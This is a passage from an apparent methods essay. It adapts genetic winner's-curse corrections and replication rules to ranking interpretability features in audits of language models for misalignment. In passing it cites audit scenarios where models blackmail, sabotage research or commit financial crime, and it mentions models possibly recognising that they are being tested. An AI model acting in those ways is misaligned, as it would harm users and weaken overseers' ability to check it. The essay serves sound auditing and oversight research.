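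Ranking by raw differences makes this worse because it favours features with high variance. Suppose that no feature has a true effect, but that 1,000 features have standard errors four times as large as those of the other two million. About 106 of the noisy features would then show differences more than 5.0 times the ordinary standard error, along with perhaps one of the others. Almost all of the top 100 would therefore come from the 1,000 noisy features. Vetter and colleagues' ranking by average shift is vulnerable to this problem.

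Dividing each score by its standard error removes the advantage that noisy features have. A feature that is active on only one prompt, however strongly, then scores exactly 1, because its average equals its estimated standard error. Geneticists usually rank by p-values, which has the same effect. But dividing by the standard error also moves small, consistent changes up the ranking. A feature for colons that rises by almost exactly 0.01 on every prompt would outrank a deception feature that rises by 1 on half of them.

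### What geneticists measured

Geneticists noticed the winner's curse when they tried to repeat each other's findings and got smaller effects. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* (Forde, Hemani and Ferguson, 2023) traces the discussion of genome-wide scans back to Göring, Terwilliger and Blangero (2001). They found that "attempts at bias correction give unsatisfactory results" and argued that only an independent sample gives accurate effect sizes. Others were unwilling to set aside part of their data for this and proposed corrections instead. Sun and Bull (2005) based theirs on the bootstrap, and Zöllner and Pritchard (2007) used the likelihood of the data given that the study had detected the variant.

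*The projack* (Zhou and Wright, 2015) gives an example from a study of psoriasis, a skin disease. The researchers tested 480,000 genetic variants in a discovery sample of 1,350 patients and 1,400 controls. The replication sample had 5,000 patients and 5,000 controls. An odds ratio of 1 means that a variant has no effect. The last column compares the logarithms of the two odds ratios.

| Nearest gene | Discovery score, in standard errors | Discovery odds ratio | Replication odds ratio | Effect remaining |
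|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLA-B | 15.3 | 2.79 | 2.64 | 95% |
| UBLCP1 | 6.2 | 1.56 | 1.44 | 82% |
| ANXA6 | 5.2 | 1.72 | 1.59 | 86% |
| IL23R | 5.1 | 1.35 | 1.13 | 41% |
| IL13 | 4.5 | 1.37 | 1.27 | 76% |
| TNFAIP3 | 4.3 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 70% |
| STAT2 | 4.3 | 1.68 | 1.34 | 56% |
| TSC1 | 4.2 | 1.26 | 1.09 | 37% |
| SMARCA4 | 4.2 | 1.37 | 1.09 | 27% |
| IL1RN | 3.3 | 1.21 | 1.08 | 40% |

All ten effects shrank, keeping 61% of their original size on average. The variant near HLA-B, which had by far the highest discovery score, barely shrank. Among the others, the discovery score was a poor predictor of how much each effect would shrink. The variants near ANXA6 and IL23R had nearly the same score, but one kept 86% of its effect and the other 41%. A correction that gets the average loss right can therefore still be wrong for individual variants.

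Larger datasets show the same pattern. *An empirical investigation into the impact of winner's curse* reports an experiment that randomly split data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, into three parts 100 times. For variants that passed the GWAS threshold for body mass index at least once, the estimated effect in the rounds where they passed was up to five times their average estimate. For the strongest variants, the inflation was below 25%. *BR-squared* reports corrections of more than 50% for many variants in studies of psoriasis and blood sugar. Halving an effect quadruples the sample size needed to detect it, so a replication study planned from the uncorrected estimates for those variants would be less than a quarter of the necessary size.

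Correlation between variants can hide the winner's curse in a single dataset. Forde and colleagues split UK Biobank data on type 2 diabetes into halves and used each in turn as the discovery sample. In one direction, 31 variants passed the threshold, and only 6% of them had a smaller estimated effect in the other half. In the other direction, 76 variants passed, and all of them had a smaller estimated effect. The results could differ this much because many of the variants were correlated. Removing the correlated variants left only two independent signals in the first case and four in the second. A top-ten list of features with five near-duplicates could mislead an auditor in the same way.

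### Normal shrinkage

The standard correction starts from the spread of all the scores. If the true effects have variance $\tau^2$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ (the squared standard error), the observed scores have variance $\tau^2 + \sigma^2$. If both are also normally distributed around zero, the average true effect of features with a score of $x$ is

$$E[\theta \mid x] = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\, x.$$

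The factor is the share of the variance that is real. An auditor can compute the correction in four steps:

1. Compute a standard error for every feature in the dictionary, not just the top ones.
2. Compute the variance of the scores across all features.
3. Subtract the average squared standard error. What remains is an estimate of $\tau^2$.
4. Multiply each score by its factor.

Suppose the scores have a variance of 0.05 and every standard error is 0.2. Noise accounts for 0.04 of the variance, which leaves 0.01 for the true effects, so their spread $\tau$ is 0.1. The factor is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, and a feature with an observed effect of 1.0 gets a corrected effect of 0.2. This correction is drastic, but a score of 1.0 isn't unusual among two million features, since about eight would score at least that high. The corrected effect has a standard deviation of 0.09, which gives a 95% interval from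 about 0.02 to 0.38. This doesn't overlap with the ordinary interval, which runs from 0.61 to 1.39.

With four times as many prompts, the standard error falls to 0.1 and the factor rises to 0.5, so an observed effect of 1.0 would become 0.5. But the same feature would be very unlikely to score 1.0 again, because with less noise the highest of two million scores would be only about 0.7. The table shows what happens to the top feature as the number of prompts grows.

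| Prompts | Standard error | Factor | Typical top score | Its average true effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.12 | 0.22 |
| 4 times as many | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 16 times as many | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

With more prompts, the top score falls by half while the true effect of the top-ranked feature doubles. Top scores from audits with different numbers of prompts therefore aren't directly comparable, and the audit with the lower top score may well have found the more important features.

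Shrinkage reorders the list only if the standard errors differ, because equal standard errors shrink every score by the same factor. In the example, the feature with a score of 0.6 and a standard error of 0.1 has a corrected effect of 0.3, so it moves above the feature with a score of 1.0 and a standard error of 0.2. This ranking seems a better compromise than the other two, because noisy features lose their advantage and tiny, consistent effects stay tiny.

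The formula has no term for selection, and *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) explains when this is legitimate. The paper estimates the effects of product changes that Meta launched because they did well in an experiment. If the changes are all different and the assumed distribution of true effects is right, the corrected estimate holds for any score, including the ones that led to a launch. But if someone tests a single change repeatedly and keeps only the successful experiments, the estimate needs a further adjustment. An auditor who scores one suspicious feature on ten sets of prompts and reports only the sets on which it did well needs to make the same adjustment.

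### Tweedie's formula

The normal distribution is only a guess about the true effects. Tweedie's formula makes do without it. Let $z = x/\sigma$ be the score in standard errors and $p(z)$ the density of such scores across all features, which is roughly the histogram. Then

$$E[\mu \mid z] = z + \frac{d}{dz}\log p(z).$$

The proof takes one line. If the true effects have density $\pi(\mu)$, then $p(z) = \int \phi(z-\mu)\,\pi(\mu)\,d\mu$, and differentiating gives

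$$p'(z) = \int (\mu - z)\,\phi(z-\mu)\,\pi(\mu)\,d\mu = p(z)\left(E[\mu\mid z] - z\right).$$

Dividing by $p(z)$ gives the formula, which no longer contains the unknown density $\pi$, so the correction can be computed from the histogram alone. The correction is small where the histogram is nearly flat and large where it falls steeply, because there most features with a score of $z$ come from the much larger number with lower true values and were raised by noise. Suppose 100 features score around 5 and 60 around 6. The logarithm of the count falls by about 0.5 between them, so a feature at 5.5 is corrected to about 5.0. In the example with normal effects, the slope at $z = 5$ is −4, which lowers $z$ to 1 and again reduces a score of 1.0 to 0.2.

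Auditors care about the far end of the histogram, where most bins hold one feature or none, too few to estimate the slope reliably. Forde and colleagues describe a version for genetics, by Ferguson and others (2013), that fits a smooth curve to the bin counts. They also test five ways to stabilise the curve's tails. One makes the curve a straight line on the logarithmic scale beyond the tenth most extreme score on each side, and another forces the curve to keep falling.

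Forde and colleagues also propose a bootstrap that avoids estimating the slope. They add random noise to every score, in proportion to its standard error, and rank the variants again. For each place in the new ranking, they record how far the variant's noisy score exceeds its original one. Then they smooth these differences with a curve and subtract the result from the original scores. The added noise should inflate the top scores about as much as the original estimation error did. The method needs only a score and a standard error for each variant, and one round of added noise is enough because the curve averages over neighbouring places.

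An auditor who has kept every feature's score on every prompt can use Zhou and Wright's projack method. It ranks the features on, say, four fifths of the data, takes the top feature's score from the remaining fifth, and averages the results over many random divisions. The held-out fifth had no influence on the ranking, so selection does not inflate the top feature's score there. In simulations the estimate was nearly unbiased and left isolated extreme scores unchanged, as it should. However, it estimates the average true effect of whichever feature ranks first, and that feature may differ from one division to the next.

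### Correcting for a cut-off

All of these methods need the scores of the whole dictionary. Someone who sees only the published top of a list can use a conditional likelihood instead, which requires the score, its standard error and the cut-off. Ghosh, Zou and Wright introduced a simple version for GWAS in *Estimating odds ratios in genome scans* (2008). Readers see a score only if it passed the cut-off, so the likelihood of a true effect $\mu$ has to be divided by the probability of passing:

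$$L_c(\mu) = \frac{\phi(z-\mu)}{\Phi(-c+\mu)+\Phi(-c-\mu)}.$$

A small true effect rarely passes, so the denominator is small and the likelihood goes up. The corrected estimate is the $\mu$ with the highest likelihood. With a cut-off of 5 standard errors, it behaves like this:

| Observed score | 5.2 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected score | 0.7 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 6.9 |

The correction removes almost all of the estimated effect at a score of 5.2 but less than a tenth at 6.0, although the two scores differ by less than one standard error. Ghosh, Zou and Wright therefore also proposed using the mean of the likelihood curve, or the average of that mean and the peak. Zhong and Prentice similarly combined the corrected estimate with the uncorrected one. In *Correcting "winner's curse" in odds ratios from genomewide association findings* (2010), they applied this method to findings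 on several cancers and both types of diabetes, and the corrected odds ratios largely agreed with later replication studies.

Xu and colleagues proved that no unbiased estimate of the true effect exists once a score has had to pass a cut-off. The conditional estimate tends to correct large effects too much and small ones too little. It also varies widely. In one example from Zöllner and Pritchard, a replication study needed 1,261 people, but the corrected estimates implied sample sizes from about 500 to about 100,000.

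Feature rankings pose a further problem because nobody sets the cut-off in advance. An auditor could use the eleventh score as the cut-off for a top-ten list, but that score also depends partly on luck. Zhou and Wright describe a related problem in genetics, where researchers often report promising variants that missed the official threshold. Most of the ten psoriasis variants missed it, so the method using that threshold wouldn't apply to them.

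### Intervals for a winner

An auditor may prefer an honest interval to a single corrected number. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) built one for the candidate with the highest score, which Hoff and Tokdar (2025), in *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups*, explain. Let the winner's score be $y$ and the runner-up's $x$, both in standard errors. Given that the winner came first, its score must lie above $x$, so it follows a normal distribution with everything below $x$ cut off:

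$$F(y\mid\theta) = \frac{\Phi(y-\theta)-\Phi(x-\theta)}{1-\Phi(x-\theta)}.$$

The 95% interval contains every $\theta$ for which the observed $y$ lies between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of this distribution.

If the runner-up scores 5 and the winner 7, the interval runs from 4.6 to 9.0, close to the ordinary interval of 5.0 to 9.0. If the winner instead scores 5.1, the interval runs from −32 to 6.1. We would expect a candidate that needed enormous luck to win to score barely above the runner-up, so the method can't rule out extremely low true values when the scores are this close. Hoff and Tokdar prove that any interval guaranteed to contain the winner's true value 95% of the time, whichever candidate wins, has infinite expected width, however it is constructed.

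Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey therefore also propose a hybrid interval, which combines the conditional interval with a simultaneous one that covers all candidates. For two million features, a simultaneous 95% interval extends about 5.6 standard errors in each direction, so it would limit the lower end to around −0.5 instead of −32. However, the hybrid is guaranteed to contain the true effect 95% of the time only on average over all the candidates that might have won.

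Neufeld and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulation in which one candidate has a true value of 4 and the rest have zero. Simultaneous 90% intervals contained the winner's true value in 98% of all datasets, but in only 81% of those where the wrong candidate won. In those same datasets, ordinary intervals never contained it. An average guarantee may be enough for a company that wants to know how well its audits do in the long run. It is less reassuring to someone reading a single audit to learn how much "Fake or suspicious content" really increased, because the intervals are least reliable when the wrong feature has come first.

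*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids very wide intervals by changing how the list is selected. The method picks a list of $k$ candidates at random, with a probability that rises steeply with the list's total score, instead of always taking the $k$ highest scores. Any of several nearly tied candidates can then be chosen, but a clear leader is almost certain to make the list. Because the exact probability of every possible selection is known, the method can correct for the selection without cutting the distribution off at a hard edge. In the paper's first example, the older conditional intervals were about six times as long as the new ones. The chosen candidates were nearly as good as the true top scorers, and much better than those chosen from half the data. One of the paper's applications is measuring the importance of a predictive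 model's top input variables, which isn't far from ranking features inside a model. But an auditor who uses this method has to accept that repeating the selection on the same scores can produce a slightly different list.

### Which correction works best

Forde and colleagues compared the GWAS corrections on real data from UK Biobank. They split the data into halves of about 166,000 people, corrected the effects of the variants that passed the threshold in one half, and used the other half to estimate the error in the corrected effects. The table gives the mean squared error in hundred-thousandths; lower is better.

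| Method | BMI, first half | BMI, second half | Height, first half | Height, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 65 | 148 | 142 | 206 |
| Conditional likelihood (peak) | 167 | 162 | 457 | 408 |
| Conditional likelihood (mean) | 71 | 65 | 285 | 239 |
| Tweedie's formula | 36 | 58 | 109 | 146 |
| Bootstrap | 33 | 57 | 111 | 148 |
| Adjusted p-values | 39 | 56 | 115 | 149 |

The last method raises each p-value to account for the number of tests and converts the result back into a score. For example, if the top feature out of two million has a score of 5.0, its p-value rises to about 1 and its corrected score is close to zero.

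Conditional likelihood usually did worse than no correction, mainly because it lowered scores near the threshold too much. The other three methods were about equally good, and the bootstrap reduced the error by 40% on average. With a much laxer threshold, which lets in more variants that pass by luck, the three methods reduced it by 65–70%. But on the first half of the diabetes data, every correction made the estimates worse. Forde and colleagues conclude that these methods need at least 30 independent signals above the threshold to be reliable. A top-ten list can't meet this condition, but an auditor can estimate the correction from the top several hundred features, if enough of them are independent, and then apply it to the ten.

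Berman and colleagues compared corrections for business experiments, mostly with two treatments, and found that no method was best in every case. The uncorrected estimate was best when the treatments differed a lot. When they were about equally good, it was best to choose the winner with one part of the data and estimate its effect with another. The hybrid intervals were wider than necessary. Berman and colleagues also point out that someone who only wants to pick the best treatment gains nothing from correcting the winner's estimate. Correction also doesn't help when a ranking is used only to choose candidates for steering, unless the features' standard errors differ. It matters when an audit reports the size of an effect or uses it to plan how many prompts the next experiment needs.

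### Where shrinkage fails

Normal shrinkage can be badly wrong if a few features have large effects and the rest have none. Suppose again that a feature scores 1.0 with a standard error of 0.2, and compare two dictionaries of two million features each. In one, the true effects are normally distributed with a spread of 0.1. In the other, 100 features have a true effect of exactly 1.0 and the rest have none.

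| | Many small effects | A few large effects |
|---|---|---|
| Features scoring 0.8 or more | about 350 | about 150 |
| Features scoring 1.0 or more | about 8 | about 50 |
| Average true effect at a score of 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Estimate from normal shrinkage | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| Estimate with Mudd and colleagues' local factor | 0.86 | 0.86 |

In the second dictionary, the 100 real effects add little to the variance of two million scores, so normal shrinkage treats nearly everything as noise and reduces a real effect of 1.0 to 0.001. An auditor looking for sabotage or deception presumably hopes to find rare, large effects like these. Vetter and colleagues' models also resemble the second dictionary more, since a small fraction of features accounted for most of the total shift.

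Mudd and colleagues designed their method to prevent this. They replace the common variance $\tau^2$ with one for each experiment, $(x^2+\tau^2)/4$, which grows with the observed score, so the correction approaches zero for extreme scores. This preserves the large effects in the second dictionary, but in the first it gives an estimate four times too high. The auditor can't tell from a single score which dictionary they have, but they can tell from the histogram, because the number of features drops much more steeply between 0.8 and 1.0 in the first dictionary than in the second. This is a good reason to prefer Tweedie's formula or the bootstrap when all the scores are available, and to publish the histogram along with the list.

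Shrinkage also requires accurate standard errors. An auditor who treats 100 tokens from each prompt as 100 independent observations could get a standard error of 0.02 instead of 0.2. Using the four steps, the auditor would then attribute nearly all the variance to true effects and get a shrinkage factor of 0.99 instead of 0.2, so the top score would stay almost as inflated as it was before shrinkage.

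None of these corrections helps if the score is biased, because they all assume that the noise averages to zero. If the pipeline adds 0.5 to a feature's score on every prompt, the corrections can't distinguish the extra 0.5 from a real effect, and adding prompts only moves the shrinkage factor closer to 1. The tiles that Delisle and Tan found at the top of ablation rankings would probably stay there after shrinkage, because their scores come from broken cancellations inside the dictionary and would also be large on new sets of prompts.

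## Confirming top features on fresh data, as genetics does

Corrections for the winner's curse predict how far a top score will fall when someone measures the feature again. Measuring it again is usually more convincing, because the result doesn't depend on an assumption about how the true effects are distributed. Geneticists began to insist on replication after years in which most of the associations they published failed to replicate.

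### How genetics learned to replicate

Before genome-wide studies, researchers usually picked a gene that seemed relevant to a disease and tested a few variants in it. *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (Hirschhorn, Lohmueller and colleagues, 2002) reported over 600 positive associations between common variants and diseases. Of the 166 that researchers had studied three or more times, only six replicated consistently, which according to *Genetics in psychiatry* meant a positive result in at least 75% of the follow-up studies.

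Some of the other 160 were real. *Genetics in psychiatry* also describes a later analysis of 25 associations, in which pooled follow-up data supported eight. Two of the eight concerned schizophrenia, and their odds ratios were only 1.12 and 1.07, which a small study would usually miss.

Well over half of the 160 came up again at least once, but this is weak evidence. Suppose three teams follow up a false association, and each tests five variants in the gene at the 5% level and accepts any that passes. If the tests are independent, at least one team will report a success 54% of the time. Kraft, Zeggini and Ioannidis (2009), in *Replication in Genome-Wide Association Studies*, call this practice "moving the goalposts". For example, several teams "confirmed" a link between schizophrenia and the gene DTNBP1, but with different risk variants. An auditor would make the same mistake by reporting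 that the deception feature had replicated when one list had a feature for lying and the next had a feature for fraud.

The 5% significance level was also far too lenient. Kraft and colleagues consider a case where 100 of 10 million genetic variants affect a trait. For an association to be 75% likely to be real, the data must be about 300,000 times more likely if the association is real than if it is due to chance.

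In 2007, two US research institutes, the National Cancer Institute and the National Human Genome Research Institute, convened a working group to agree on standards. The NCI-NHGRI Working Group on Replication in Association Studies (2007), in *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations*, suggested that a successful replication should have:

- the same variant, or one that people almost always inherit together with it
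- an effect in the same direction and of similar size
- the same or a very similar trait, in a similar population
- the same statistical model as the original study
- a sample large enough to tell the proposed effect from no effect.

The group also wanted researchers to publish results for every variant they tested at each stage, and asked journals to print well-conducted studies that failed to replicate a finding.

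### Thresholds for a million tests and for ten

The usual GWAS threshold of $5 \times 10^{-8}$ assumes a million independent tests. Neighbouring variants are correlated because people inherit them together, so the number of independent tests is smaller than the number of variants. *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* uses an estimate of 150 independent tests per 500,000 letters of DNA in people of European descent. The genome has about three billion letters, which gives 900,000 tests. In *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008) instead used permutation on real British data and got a similar threshold of $7.2 \times 10^{-8}$.

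An auditor who tests a million features needs the same threshold, 0.05 divided by a million, while one who tests ten features chosen on other data needs only $0.05/10 = 0.005$ for each. If only increases count, these thresholds are 5.33 and 2.58 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing a threshold of $c$ standard errors, the auditor needs about

$$n = \frac{(c + 0.84)^2 s^2}{\theta^2}$$

prompts, where $\theta$ is the true effect and $s$ is its standard deviation from prompt to prompt. With $\theta = 0.2$ and $s = 0.4$, this is about 152 prompts for the whole dictionary and 47 for the ten chosen features.

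Auditors can also use permutation to find the threshold for their own dictionary. For each prompt, they randomly decide whether to swap the two snapshots, which reverses the sign of every feature's difference on that prompt. Then they record the highest score in the dictionary, in standard errors, and repeat both steps 1,000 times. The threshold is the value that the highest score exceeds in only 5% of the repetitions. This method accounts for correlated features and for rarely active features, for which the normal approximation is poor.

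A looser threshold makes sense if following up a false lead takes little time or money. Chen, Boehnke and colleagues (2021) simulated a looser threshold of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ in *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS*. Of the additional findings, 18% were false in studies of about 20,000 people and 8% in studies of more than 120,000. They consider these rates acceptable for cheap follow-up work but not for building animal models.

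For a list of steering candidates, an auditor could use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false entries. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and keeps the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest number for which

$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05\,\frac{k}{N}.$$

With a million features, a list of 100 leads can include features with p-values as high as $5 \times 10^{-6}$. The basic version can fail when tests are correlated in complicated ways, so Chen and colleagues first group correlated genetic variants and keep only the strongest from each group.

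### How often genetic findings replicate

Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, checked whether GWAS findings replicate as often as they should. Of the 332 papers they collected on measurable traits such as height, only 100 were usable. These papers reported 1,652 independent findings, of which 48% replicated at the 5% level. The uncorrected effect sizes implied that 91% would replicate. Correcting them for the winner's curse lowered the prediction to 54%.

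Palmer and Pe'er traced the rest of the gap to two problems. Thirteen papers had tested replication in people with ancestry from a different continent. Another 48 gave a single sample size for all variants, although data were often missing for some, so the replications looked more powerful than they were. In the remaining 39 papers, 457 of 707 findings replicated, and the corrected prediction was 458. Chance alone could easily have moved the count by ten, so the match is closer than expected. Palmer and Pe'er acknowledge that the two problems may be proxies for other differences between the papers. Still, the result is good evidence that the winner's curse and low power explain most failed replications in this field.

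Even in these 39 papers, 35% of the findings failed to replicate, about as many as expected given the size of the replication samples. More findings replicate when the samples are larger. *Reproducibility in the UK biobank of genome-wide significant signals* reports that 85% of 6,289 variants from earlier studies passed the strict genome-wide threshold again. The rate was 95% for measurable traits and 58% for yes-or-no traits. The rate for yes-or-no traits improved most under a more lenient threshold, which suggests that many of the failures were due to low statistical power.

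### A procedure for features

An auditor can adapt these rules as follows:

1. Before scoring anything, sort the prompts into scenario families, such as blackmail by an email assistant or sabotage of a training run, and randomly assign whole families to a discovery set and a confirmation set.
2. Rank all features on the discovery set and choose, say, ten.
3. Write down the ten features, their labels, the exact scoring pipeline, the expected direction of each effect and the pass mark.
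4. Score these ten features on the confirmation set, once.
5. Report all ten new estimates with their standard errors, including those of features that failed.

The auditor should put all prompts from the same template in either the set used to rank features or the set used to confirm them. If a template's prompts appear in both sets, a feature that responds to their shared wording will easily pass confirmation.

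In the second step, the auditor can select candidates in almost any way, including trying several scores, reading labels and following hunches. Vetter and colleagues, for example, picked around 30 candidates by hand. Neufeld and colleagues point out that an ordinary confidence interval from the confirmation data remains valid after such an improvised selection, as long as those data are independent of the data used for selection. Conditional intervals for a winner, by contrast, require an exact description of how the selection worked.

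Fixing the labels beforehand prevents an auditor from renaming "placeholder text" as "fake content" after seeing where the feature is active in the new scenarios. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) treats automatic labels as hypotheses and tests them on examples that were not used to write them.

The pass mark should include a minimum effect size as well as a significance threshold. With 10,000 prompts and $s = 0.4$, the standard error is 0.004, so an increase of 0.011 would pass a threshold of 2.58 standard errors. Fine-tuning probably changes many features by amounts this small. The auditor could require the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed half the corrected discovery effect, which is one way to make the working group's "similar magnitude" precise.

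If the claim is about scenarios in general, the auditor must treat each family as one observation, so 500 prompts from three families are a sample of three. A simple sign test counts the families in which a feature's average change is positive. If the feature hasn't really changed, its average change within a family is about as likely to be negative as positive. The chance of seven increases in seven families is then 1/128, or 0.008, which misses the threshold of 0.005. With eight families it is 1/256, or 0.004. An auditor who uses this test on ten features therefore needs at least eight confirmation families, and with exactly eight, all of them must show an increase.

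The winner's curse can also make the confirmation set too small. Suppose the discovery score was 0.30 but the true effect is 0.15, again with $s = 0.4$. Planning with 0.30 gives 21 prompts, but detecting the true effect requires about 83. With 21, the feature would fail confirmation about four times in five, even though its effect is real. Zhou and Wright list wrong verdicts of "not replicated" among the harms of uncorrected estimates.

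The last step includes the features that failed because reporting only those that passed would bring back the winner's curse. A feature with an 80% chance of passing scores about 10% too high on average when it passes, and one with a 20% chance scores about 80% too high.

### Dividing the prompts

More discovery prompts make it more likely that an important feature reaches the top ten, but leave fewer for confirming it. Suppose that one feature out of a million has a real effect, which would be 6 standard errors if the auditor used all the prompts. To reach the top ten, it has to beat the tenth-highest score among the others, which is about 4.27 standard errors. To be confirmed, it needs 2.58. If a share $f$ of the prompts goes to discovery, the chance of both is

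$$\Phi(6\sqrt{f} - 4.27)\;\Phi(6\sqrt{1-f} - 2.58).$$

| Share used for discovery | Reaches the top ten | Passes confirmation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 99% | 16% |
| 50% | 49% | 95% | 47% |
| 65% | 71% | 83% | 60% |
| 80% | 86% | 54% | 47% |

In this example, using about two thirds of the prompts for discovery works best, because standing out among a million features is much harder than passing a test among ten. An auditor who mainly wants a precise effect size should keep more prompts for confirmation.

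Confirming features on new prompts is often better than splitting the existing ones. The NCI-NHGRI working group preferred independent data for replication because splitting one well-powered study can produce two inconclusive ones. Geneticists may have no more patients to recruit, especially for rare diseases, but auditors can usually use all their existing prompts for discovery and write new families of prompts for confirmation. They mainly need to split when new data are hard to collect, as with long agent runs or rare misbehaviour.

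### Joint analysis

Splitting wastes information even when the auditor divides the prompts well. Suppose a feature scores 9 standard errors on the discovery half and 2.4 on the confirmation half. It narrowly fails the test of ten features. But the score for all the prompts together is

$$z = \sqrt{f}\,z_1 + \sqrt{1-f}\,z_2 = \frac{9 + 2.4}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 8.1,$$

well above the threshold of 5.33 for a million features.

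Skol and colleagues (2006), in *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis*, recommended combining the data in this way for all two-stage GWAS. To save money, researchers in these studies tested many variants on some participants, then only the most promising ones on the rest. Skol and colleagues showed that joint analysis almost always detects more real associations than treating the second stage as a separate replication, even though it needs a stricter threshold. *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2010) explains that joint analysis detects more because it uses the strength of the first-stage evidence, whereas a separate replication uses only the fact that a variant passed the first cut-off.

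For the feature with a total effect of 6 standard errors, suppose the auditor uses half the prompts to choose the top 1,000 features. A separate test on the other half then finds the feature 56% of the time, and joint analysis finds it 72% of the time. When the auditor ranks features by activation difference, every feature already has a score on every prompt, so choosing a subset first saves no computation. The auditor can test the whole dictionary on all the prompts, which finds the feature 75% of the time.

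However, joint analysis gives a poor estimate of an effect's size. If the true effect is 0.20 and the two halves give 0.32 and 0.20, the combined estimate is 0.26, which is 30% too high. Palmer and Pe'er therefore left such combined estimates out of their method. An auditor can use all the prompts to decide whether a feature changed, and only the confirmation set to estimate by how much. Neufeld and colleagues describe an alternative called data carving, which estimates the effect from all the data while correcting for the selection on one part. It is more powerful than splitting, but it often requires difficult calculations and has little ready-made software.

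If nobody has looked at the confirmation set, the auditor also doesn't need to correct for how many analyses came before, an advantage that power calculations don't show. The threshold for a million features corrects for choosing among features, but not among scores, layers or ways of filtering the prompts. An auditor who tried five scores and kept the most striking list should divide the threshold by five again, and few people keep count of everything they tried.

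### From new prompts to another team

How much a replication adds depends on what has changed since the discovery. The table runs from the weakest form to the strongest.

| What is new | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Prompts from the same families | Luck in which prompts the auditor drew |
| Scenario families | A response to the wording or format of particular scenarios |
| Dictionary | An accident of one dictionary's training |
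| Team, with its own prompts, pipeline and dictionary | Choices and errors specific to the first team |

When another team reruns the original code on the original prompts, it mostly checks for software errors, so its work belongs near the top of the table. Kraft and colleagues note that some differences between studies make a replication more credible, because a bias in the first study is less likely to recur. But more replications won't reveal a bias that all the studies share. Palmer and Pe'er, whose figures cover only replications within the original papers, warn that independent teams might succeed much less often.

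It makes sense to begin with small changes, because if another team changes everything at once and the feature fails to replicate, nobody can tell whether the prompts, the dictionary or luck was responsible. Kraft and colleagues treat a false positive as the default explanation for a failure if the new study was large enough. Researchers who instead blame a difference between the studies should give evidence for it, and any explanation they thought of only afterwards needs its own test.

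An auditor who uses a new dictionary first has to decide which of its features matches the original one. The working group asked that a substitute genetic variant have a squared correlation close to 1 with the original. The common rule for matching features requires a cosine of at least 0.7, which is a squared cosine of at least 0.49. The two measures aren't identical, but a geneticist would be unlikely to accept a match this loose as the same variant.

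The feature "Fake or suspicious content" ranked in the top five on all four misalignment lists in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it has passed more than the weakest test. The lists cover different subjects, including blackmail, research sabotage and financial crime, and a lucky draw of prompts is unlikely to explain four such high ranks among a million features. But the same team used the same dictionary each time, so the feature hasn't passed the two strongest tests.

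Whether the four lists count as new scenario families depends on how similar the prompts are. If they share a template, perhaps with an invented company, a set of tools and a convenient secret, a feature that responds to the template would rank high on all four, and the lists would amount to one replication covering several subjects. A feature for colons after JSON field names was also in the top ten on three of the lists, which is some evidence that format matters. Anthropic could test this by putting harmless tasks into the same format and rewriting the harmful scenarios as ordinary chats or emails. If the feature's increase depends on the format, it may still reflect a growing recognition of tests, but it would provide little evidence about blackmail or sabotage.

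### Correlated variants and overlapping features

The variant most strongly associated with a trait often doesn't affect it. It may just lie close on the chromosome to the variant that does, so people usually inherit both. Geneticists therefore count regions rather than variants. Chen and colleagues group the most significant variant with every variant within a million DNA letters whose squared correlation with it is above 0.1, then repeat this with the remaining variants.

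An auditor can likewise group features whose activity rises and falls together across prompts, and report the strongest one in each group. If ten confirmed features form two groups, they should count as two findings.

The parallel with genetics is weaker than it looks, however. Genetic variants have a fixed order along chromosomes, and geneticists can use public reference data to look up how variants correlate in a population. Features have no fixed order, and retraining the dictionary can change how it splits a concept into features. Correlations among features also depend on the prompts. For example, a feature for corporate email and one for threats may always be active together in a set of machine-written blackmail scenarios. Only scenarios with one and not the other could show which of them matters.

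### Ancestry and prompt format

Confounding by ancestry is a well-known danger in genetics. If the patients in a study have more northern European ancestors than the healthy controls, every variant more common in northern Europe will seem associated with the disease. Adding participants doesn't remove this bias, which Kraft and colleagues warn can be as large as the real effects of common variants.

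Prompt format can mislead auditors in the same way. If all the misalignment tests are long agent scenarios and the control set consists of short chat questions, any feature for long agent scenarios may seem to be related to misalignment. Geneticists can compare members of the same family, who share much of their ancestry. The equivalent for features is to write a harmful and a harmless version of every scenario in the same format, and compare how much the feature changed on each:

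$$D_i = \Delta_i^{\text{harmful}} - \Delta_i^{\text{harmless}}.$$

A feature that responds only to format has a $D_i$ near zero.

Such matching can also hide a real effect. When three teams compared their results on type 2 diabetes, a variant in the gene FTO was among the strongest signals in one study but not in another. Kraft and colleagues explain that the second team had matched patients and controls by body mass index. The variant raises the risk of diabetes by raising body weight, so the matching removed the effect. Similarly, if the feature "Fake or suspicious content" responds to the artificial style of test scenarios, comparing them with harmless versions in the same style would cancel its increase. The auditor could correctly conclude that the increase isn't specific to misbehaviour, but not that there was no increase.

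### Prompt populations and changing models

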